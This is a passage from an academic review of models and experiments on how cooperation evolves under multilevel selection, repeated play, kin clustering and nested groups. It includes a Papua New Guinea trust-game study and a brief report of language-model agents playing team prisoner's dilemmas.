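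The later paper *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* also models contests between pairs of groups. It gives necessary conditions for cooperation to last under prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a conjectured minimum strength of selection between groups.

### Why the combination works better

Efferson and colleagues call cooperation super-additive when the two mechanisms together produce more of it than the sum of what each produces alone. The next table summarises their results for populations where ambiguous reciprocity was possible. Repeated play alone produced little cooperation in every case.

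| Migrants per group of 24 | When they moved | Contests alone | Contests with repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Before play | Cooperation only if the richer group was very likely to win | Large super-additive gains, even if the result was less certain |
| 8 | After play | Little or none | Large super-additive gains |
| 16 | Before play | Little or none | Large super-additive gains |
| 16 | After play | Little or none | No large super-additive gains |

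Cooperation could evolve even when a population started with only selfish people and its groups never moved. High migration after play was still a serious obstacle.

The payoffs in the earlier example help to explain why the combination is so effective. In a one-off game, a second mover who receives a full transfer earns 3 by giving nothing back and 2 by giving everything, so contests have to outweigh an advantage of 1. In a long relationship, an ambiguous reciprocator among lenient escalators gains only 0.07 per game. But once ambiguous reciprocators have taken over a group, its members earn 1.5 per game, compared with 2 in a group of escalators. Repetition makes the individual's gain from cooperating less very small, while the group's loss stays large.

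Contests can therefore protect cooperation even when groups are similar. In the simulations, differences between groups accounted for only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies. If we treat that share as a rough measure of assortment, Hamilton's rule would require the benefit of cooperation in one-off games to be about 14 to 25 times the cost, but the benefit in the simulated games was only twice the cost.

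When the combination succeeded, people gave a lot and escalated with members of their own group, but gave little and de-escalated with outsiders. Games with outsiders had little effect on reproduction in this scenario, so selection on strategies toward outsiders was weak. The response to a generous outsider mattered least, because outsiders rarely gave much. Efferson and colleagues attribute part of the de-escalation to chance changes in that response.

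### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues tested these predictions with adults from the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. They chose the region because state institutions have relatively little influence there. The groups lived about 30 km apart and knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them.

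Each participant received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour. The first mover could give any whole number of kina to the second mover, and the experimenter doubled it. Before learning the amount, the second mover decided how much to give back for each of the six possible transfers, and the experimenter doubled that amount too. Each pair played once, and participants knew only their partner's group.

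| Role | Partner from own group | Partner from other group |
|---|---|---|
| First movers | 36 people; high transfers | 37 people; low transfers |
| Second movers | 36 people; escalated | 34 people; de-escalated |

The odds that a first mover gave at least a given amount were 6.3 times as high when the partner came from the same group, and the odds for second movers were 4.7 times as high. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Second movers also gave back more when they received more, whichever group their partner came from. When an outsider gave nothing, almost all second movers gave nothing back.

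### What can two communities show about ancestral selection?

The experiment is good evidence that these participants favoured their own group, but much weaker evidence about why. They may have learned during their lives that people nearby return favours and people 30 km away rarely have the chance to.

Even a selfish first mover might behave as the participants did. Giving one more kina is profitable if the partner then gives back more than half a kina extra, because the amount given back doubles. Someone who expected this from her own group but not from the other would give more to her own group even if she cared about neither. Second movers' choices are better evidence of social motives, since a purely selfish player would give nothing back in a single anonymous game.

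The results also cannot distinguish the combined explanation from one version of the repetition hypothesis. When Efferson and colleagues excluded ambiguous reciprocity, repeated play alone led to generous reciprocity within groups. One-off play led to low transfers and de-escalation, which they predicted for dealings with outsiders. Together, these predictions match the behaviour in Papua New Guinea without assuming any contests between groups. The case for contests therefore depends mainly on the simulations, particularly on whether repetition fails without contests.

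Two communities also provide only one pair of groups. Comparing many communities with different histories of conflict could test whether rivalry goes with stronger cooperation within groups. Even if it does, culture could produce the pattern without genetic selection.

Cooperation varies with history and culture. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. People's beliefs about others' cooperation, their social norms and their preferences all influenced whether they cooperated, but these influences varied in strength between countries in ways related to historical and cultural differences. Overall, 69% of participants cooperated (University of Bonn, 2026). Cooperation in a single game is therefore common well beyond the Western Highlands, but this does not show which ancestral conditions produced it.

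### A test with language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) adapted the three scenarios to artificial agents. Two teams of three agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the same language model controlling all six. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small models and measured how often the agents cooperated.

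| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. In the rivalry condition, agents played only against the other team, so they could not cooperate with teammates. Comparing the two conditions is therefore a poor test of whether the mechanisms strengthen each other.

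The conditions also differed in whether agents were instructed to aim for the highest personal score, the highest team score or both. Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated more in the first round of the combined condition, when they did not know which team their opponent belonged to. But two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent pursuing a high team score had a reason to start by cooperating. The strategies did not evolve, so the experiment measures how models respond to instructions, not what natural selection would favour.

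### Does repetition also fail with yes-or-no choices?

In *Super-Additive Cooperation*, a 2022 working-paper version of their article, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues limited their claim to actions that vary continuously. In the published article, they also cite studies of yes-or-no choices in which cooperation became less stable when strategies could take more of the past into account.

Instability also arises when players make yes-or-no choices rather than graded transfers. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which covers this case, notes that researchers often restrict the available strategies to make the mathematics manageable. Without such restrictions, indirect invasions can still end cooperation, although it may return quickly.

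Graded amounts alone do not explain the collapse either, because ambiguous reciprocity also exists when players can only cooperate or defect. LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, showed that many graded strategies have an exact yes-or-no counterpart. In an endless game, a player who gives 0.3 after receiving nothing and 0.7 after receiving everything earns the same, on average, as one who cooperates with a 30% chance after a defection and a 70% chance after cooperation. This holds whenever the amount given changes linearly with the amount received.

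The size of the benefit may matter more. LaPorte and Nowak studied a simple model in which a random new strategy replaces the residents if it earns more against them than they earn with each other, and occasionally regardless of payoffs. Cooperation averaged more than 50% only when the benefit was more than about 4.4 times the cost, or 3.4 times if players never gave less after receiving more. Efferson and colleagues used a benefit of twice the cost, and four times in an additional test, so this simpler model also predicts little cooperation in their games. The model suggests that with a larger benefit, repetition might succeed without contests.

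Frequent experimentation may also help reciprocity last. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, found that populations often ended up defecting when players mainly imitated others, but direct reciprocity produced stable cooperation when players also explored new strategies. Frequent mutation kept cooperation high in the large well-mixed populations that Nowak simulated. Efferson and colleagues' populations had 960 members, close to the 1,000 in many of Nowak's simulations, but people competed to reproduce within groups of 24. Repetition may therefore have failed partly because competition was so local.

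## What do larger groups and subgroups within groups change?

Reciprocity is much harder to start in a large group than in a pair, because players who stop cooperating to punish one defector also hurt everyone else. Clusters of relatives can start reciprocity if cooperators tolerate some free riding. Subgroups can also help, but what benefits a subgroup may harm the larger group.

### One game for the whole group

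In most of the models so far, people reciprocate in pairs, even when they live in groups. But hunting, defending a village and many other activities involve the whole group at once. Suppose each cooperator in a group of n gives up c to create a benefit b, which the other members share equally. In the running example, with nine cooperators and one defector, each cooperator earns 1.67 per round and the defector earns 3, the same as in the earlier group of ten.

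The defector keeps earning 3 as long as the nine cooperators keep cooperating. They can leave the defector with nothing by stopping, but each of them then loses 1.67 per round. In separate two-player games, each cooperator could stop helping the defector and keep cooperating with the other eight.

A strict reciprocator cooperates in the first round and continues only while everyone else does. Once all players use this strategy, it resists defectors under the same condition as in a fixed pair, δ > c/b. The difficulty is getting there. If a share x of a large population consists of strict reciprocators and groups form at random, a reciprocator's group contains no defectors with probability xⁿ⁻¹. Strict reciprocators out-earn AllD players only if

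xⁿ⁻¹ > c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

| Group size | Share needed to start, 5 expected rounds | Share needed to start, 100 expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 59% | 27% |
| 10 | 79% | 56% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% |

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached this pessimistic conclusion in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988). They also considered whether assortment could help, assuming that each of a reciprocator's companions is independently a reciprocator with probability r. In the running example with δ = 0.8, rare strict reciprocators need an r above 0.09 in pairs, 0.21 in groups of three and 0.31 in groups of five. In groups of ten they need 0.33, the same as in a one-off game, so repetition hardly helps.

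More tolerant reciprocators keep cooperating as long as enough group members do, but their tolerance gives members a reason to defect. If five cooperators in a group of ten are enough and six are cooperating, any one of the six can stop contributing without ending cooperation.

Duffy and Xie found that larger groups can make cooperation easier to sustain among players who already use the contagion strategy. According to *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, adding players to each game makes cooperation harder, while larger populations tend to make it easier in two-player games.

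### Relatives come in clusters

Boyd and Richerson assume independent companions, which is unrealistic when assortment comes from kinship, because if one member of a group shares a recent ancestor with you, others probably do too. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012) worked out how much difference this makes in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*.

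In one model, groups with higher average payoffs produce more of the next generation's groups, and members with higher payoffs leave more offspring within each group. A fixed share of individuals then moves to random groups. Even when cooperators are rare overall, a few groups end up with many of them.

In groups of 50 with r = 0.1, a rare cooperator would be in a group with at least a third cooperators only about once in 76,000 cases if each companion were independently a cooperator with probability r. Under the distribution that Schonmann and colleagues derived for large groups, this happens about once in 40 cases.

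Their cooperators stop if the share of members who cooperated in the last round falls below c/b, the level at which cooperating breaks even. If payoffs have only small effects on reproduction and groups are large, these cooperators spread when rare if

r + (T − 1) r (1 − c/b)^(1/r) > c/b,

where T is the average number of rounds. Without the middle term, this is Hamilton's rule. The middle term is the later gain in the few groups with enough cooperators to continue. These are the results for b = 3 and c = 1:

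| Average rounds | Lowest r in pairs (tit-for-tat) | Lowest r in large groups | Most migrants per group per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

If companions were independent, the figure for large groups would stay at 0.33 no matter how long the game lasted. Large groups still need far more assortment than pairs, but Schonmann and colleagues point out that several species, including humans, have relatedness in the required range.

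Whether cooperators can spread depends heavily on how much free riding they tolerate. In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) studied strategies that continue only if a given share of the group cooperates. In the running example with 1,000 rounds, their equation gives the lowest r at which these strategies can spread as about 0.08 if that share is 40%, 0.17 if it is 80% and 0.25 if it is 95%. Cooperators who insist on nearly universal cooperation can therefore spread only among close relatives.

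### Bands of hunter-gatherers

*Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014), by the same researchers, applies the idea to people. Foragers typically live in bands of 10 to 100 people, and many anthropologists believe that these bands belong to larger groups that share a language. In the model, people move freely between bands but rarely leave the larger group, so relatedness within a band comes from the larger group's partial isolation.

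Genetic studies of present-day foragers estimate this relatedness at anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07. The next table applies the model's formula to the running example, with each contribution shared among all members, including the contributor. Cooperators keep cooperating as long as they gain by it, which takes four cooperators in a band of ten and 14 in a band of 40.

| Relatedness | Rounds needed in a band of 10 | Rounds needed in a band of 40 |
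|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 31 | About 330 |
| 0.01 | About 7,500 | Nearly a billion |

A band might share food hundreds of times in a generation, but it would not fight hundreds of wars. This kind of reciprocity could therefore have started in small bands if the higher estimate is right, but hardly at all if the lower one is. The calculation is also a best case because it assumes successful groups can grow or send out extra offspring, which avoids the cancellation in Taylor's model of fixed-size patches.

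Even when such cooperators can spread, they usually don't take over. As they become more common, more defectors are in bands where cooperation continues, and the two types settle into a lasting mixture. Strategies that need few cooperators spread most easily, but they also leave the most free riders. Boyd and colleagues compare this to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for.

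Tolerant reciprocity does not explain well why nearly everyone in a group would cooperate. Almost all Turkana men in East Africa, for example, take part in warfare, although no formal institution forces them to. Boyd and colleagues think punishment is a better explanation, since a minority willing to punish can make it worthwhile for everyone to contribute.

### Local mixing inside global mixing

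In Szöllősi and Derényi's *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations* (2007), individuals play and compete within local populations of N members. When a member dies, either a local player's offspring or a migrant from the wider population replaces it. Local populations with higher payoffs produce more offspring to compete for each vacancy, so they take in fewer migrants.

Suppose one local population consists entirely of cooperators with an average payoff of 3, including a baseline of 1, and another consists of defectors with a payoff of 1. If the strength of global mixing is also 1, migrants fill 25% of vacancies among the cooperators and 50% among the defectors. Half the migrants are cooperators and half are defectors, so cooperators lose 12.5% of the vacancies in their own population to defectors and fill 25% in the other. But once a local population contains both types, its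 defectors do better than its cooperators. Cooperators have better prospects in small local populations than in large ones because chance keeps small populations different from each other.

Szöllősi and Derényi find that cooperation dominates if b/c is greater than N. (Their abstract reverses the inequality, but their discussion and the mechanism both support this direction.) The rule resembles b/c > k for networks, though nesting may contribute less to it than the resemblance suggests. When payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, the model's equations give a threshold of exactly N if each cooperator shares equally in the benefit it creates. A cooperator then gets b/N back from each act, so b/c > N means that this return exceeds c. If all the benefit goes to others, local competition cancels it, and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation.

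In Szöllősi and Derényi's repeated game, AllC, AllD and tit-for-tat players play ten rounds. They subtract 0.8 per game from tit-for-tat's payoff because the strategy is more complicated.

| Strategy | Total against a cooperator or tit-for-tat player | Total against AllD |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | 30 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.2 | 8.3 |

Without defectors, AllC displaces tit-for-tat, and AllD can then take over. But tit-for-tat earns more than AllC when defectors make up over about 10% of the local population. A steady inflow of defectors can therefore limit AllC and help cooperation last, much as frequent mutation does in the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues.

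Cooperation persists only if mixing between local populations is moderate. Defectors take over every local population if mixing is very weak, and they also win if it is very strong, because the whole population then behaves as if it were well mixed. At intermediate strengths, some local populations consist almost entirely of defectors and supply migrants to others, where cooperation, defection and reciprocity keep replacing one another.

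### Adding a third level

The reasoning in Traulsen and Nowak's group-splitting model also works with more levels. Suppose there are l clusters of m groups, with n people in each group. Full groups occasionally split, and full clusters split more rarely. There is no migration, and payoffs have only small effects on reproduction.

As with two levels, a cooperator's descendants face a disadvantage proportional to (n − 1)c + b within their own group, then an advantage of (m − 1)(b − c) while the group takes over its cluster. The third level adds a further advantage of (l − 1)(b − c) while the cluster takes over the population. Selection favours cooperation if

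b/c > 1 + n/(m + l − 3).

In one cluster of 20 groups with 20 people each, cooperation needs a benefit of about 2.1 times its cost. With ten such clusters, the threshold falls to 1.7. If those 200 groups all competed directly, it would be only 1.1, because a cooperative group would have 199 rivals to replace. With clusters, it replaces 19 other groups and its cluster replaces nine others. Adding a level of clusters therefore helps cooperation when it brings in more groups, but not when it only divides groups that already competed with each other.

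### When cooperation at one level is defection at another

When members cooperate to help their group compete with another, they may make everyone worse off. *Hierarchical Prisoner's Dilemma in Hierarchical Public-Goods Game* (Fujimoto, Sagawa and Kaneko, 2016) models two groups that compete for a fixed resource. Each group's share depends on its size and how much its members contribute to the contest. Because the resource is fixed, these contributions are a pure loss to the two groups combined, like spending on an arms race.

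Suppose each group has 15 members and the resource is worth 100. Members can pay whatever is best for their group, or each can pay only what is worthwhile personally, which is very little. These are a group's total payoffs after costs:

| | Other group pays in full | Other group pays little |
|---|---|---|
| Own group pays in full | 25 | 88 |
| Own group pays little | 6 | 48 |

Each group does better by paying in full whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither does. The groups therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which funding the contest counts as defection, even though members who fund it are cooperating with their own group. When selfish members of both groups dodge the payments, each group's payoff rises from 25 to 48. A group that solves its free-rider problem is better off than before only as long as its rival does not do the same.

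The dilemma can disappear when one group is much larger. With 25 members against five and a strong advantage for numbers, the small group gets 0.03 of the 100 if both groups contribute in full, but 0.29 if its members contribute little, because the large group contributes more against a stronger rival.

In the model by Ispolatov and colleagues, a group's move against its neighbours is its members' average level of cooperation, so an individual who cooperates more also makes the group more generous to other groups. Selection therefore favours defection at both the individual and group levels, and whether cooperation survives depends on how neighbouring groups replace one another.

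Cooperation disappeared, even without selection inside groups, when the groups with the highest payoffs in the whole population were the most likely to split and an offshoot replaced a random neighbour. It could survive if the offshoot instead replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff. When the neighbour is random, one cooperative group often just displaces another, as cooperators do in Taylor's model. Replacing the neighbour with the lower payoff makes it more likely that a cooperative group displaces an uncooperative one. Cooperation was still possible when the group that split was chosen at random, as long as its offshoot replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff.

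### How much contact should subgroups have?

Some contact between subgroups lets cooperation spread from one to another, but too much turns them into a single group. Jiang and Perc (2013) simulated two networks of players in *Spreading of cooperative behaviour across interdependent groups*. Each player had six neighbours in their own network and, with some probability, replaced one of these neighbours with a player from the other network. Mutual cooperation paid 1, cheating a cooperator usually paid 1.18, and every other outcome paid 0.

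Cooperation was most common when an intermediate share of players had a link to the other network. Players with such links were also more likely to cooperate than the rest. When both networks were regular, however, links increased cooperation only if the payoff for cheating was above about 1.15. At lower payoffs for cheating, cooperation could do well within each network, and links mostly reduced it.

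Contact between groups may be only part of the explanation, because each new link between groups replaced one inside the first network, where most of the rise and fall in cooperation happened. Jiang and Perc attribute much of the benefit to having fewer internal links. A test that added links between groups without removing any others would separate the two effects.

A hierarchy may also have an optimal number of levels. In the simulations of *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on hierarchical lattices*, players earned the most with four levels. Cooperation in these simulations was always least common at the bottom level.

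### Belonging to several groups

Real subgroups overlap, since the same person may have colleagues, neighbours and teammates who don't know each other. Corina Tarnita and colleagues modelled this in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Set Structured Populations* (2009). Each person belongs to K of M possible groups and plays a one-off donation game with each fellow member, once for every group they share. People copy the strategies of successful players from anywhere in the population. They usually copy those players' groups too, but sometimes join groups at random.

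In a large population where new strategies are rare and payoffs have small effects, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > K(ν + 2)/(M − K) + M(ν² + 3ν + 3)/((M − K)ν(ν + 2)),

where ν is twice the population size multiplied by the chance of joining random groups. If people rarely do so, cooperators cannot get away from the defectors who have followed them. If they do so very often, group membership says little about whether someone cooperates. The next table uses the most favourable ν for ten possible groups.

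| Groups each person belongs to | Lowest b/c for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 7.2 |

The running example only just passes when each person belongs to two groups. If people belong to more groups, any two of them are more likely to share one, so the population becomes closer to well mixed. Cooperators can recover some of the lost advantage by helping only people who share several groups with them.

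People may also copy whole groups rather than individuals. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) simulated public goods games on hypergraphs, networks where one link can join more than two people. Players could differ in whether they looked for successful individuals or successful groups to imitate. Learning from successful groups promoted cooperation, and cooperation made this way of learning more common. Groups of intermediate size helped cooperators most.

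### Choosing between self, subgroup and everyone

In a nested dilemma, people divide money among themselves, their subgroup and a larger group. Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran such an experiment in six countries for *Globalization and Human Cooperation* (2009). Participants divided ten tokens among a private account, an account for their local group of four, and a "world" account for twelve people, made up of the local group and two groups from other countries. The experimenters doubled the tokens in the local account and tripled those in the world account, then divided each account equally among its members.

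| Where one token goes | Giver receives | Giver's local group receives in total | All twelve receive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local account | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| World account | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

A selfish player keeps everything, and a player who cares only about the local group gives everything to the local account. Giving to the world account produces the most in total, but the giver's local group gets no more from it than if the giver had kept the token. The local group therefore gets less when a player gives to the world account instead of the local one.

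Participants gave more to the world account if they lived in a more globalised country or had more international contact themselves. Contact may make people willing to cooperate with a wider group, but people who already trust foreigners may seek out more contact.

How people think of the groups also matters. In *"Me Versus Just Us Versus Us All"* (2002), Arjaan Wit and Norbert Kerr led participants to see themselves as separate individuals, as members of subgroups or as one large group. This affected how participants divided their resources between themselves, their subgroup and the whole group. Theories based only on payoffs and matching rules would not predict this, unless the way participants saw themselves also changed what they expected others to do.
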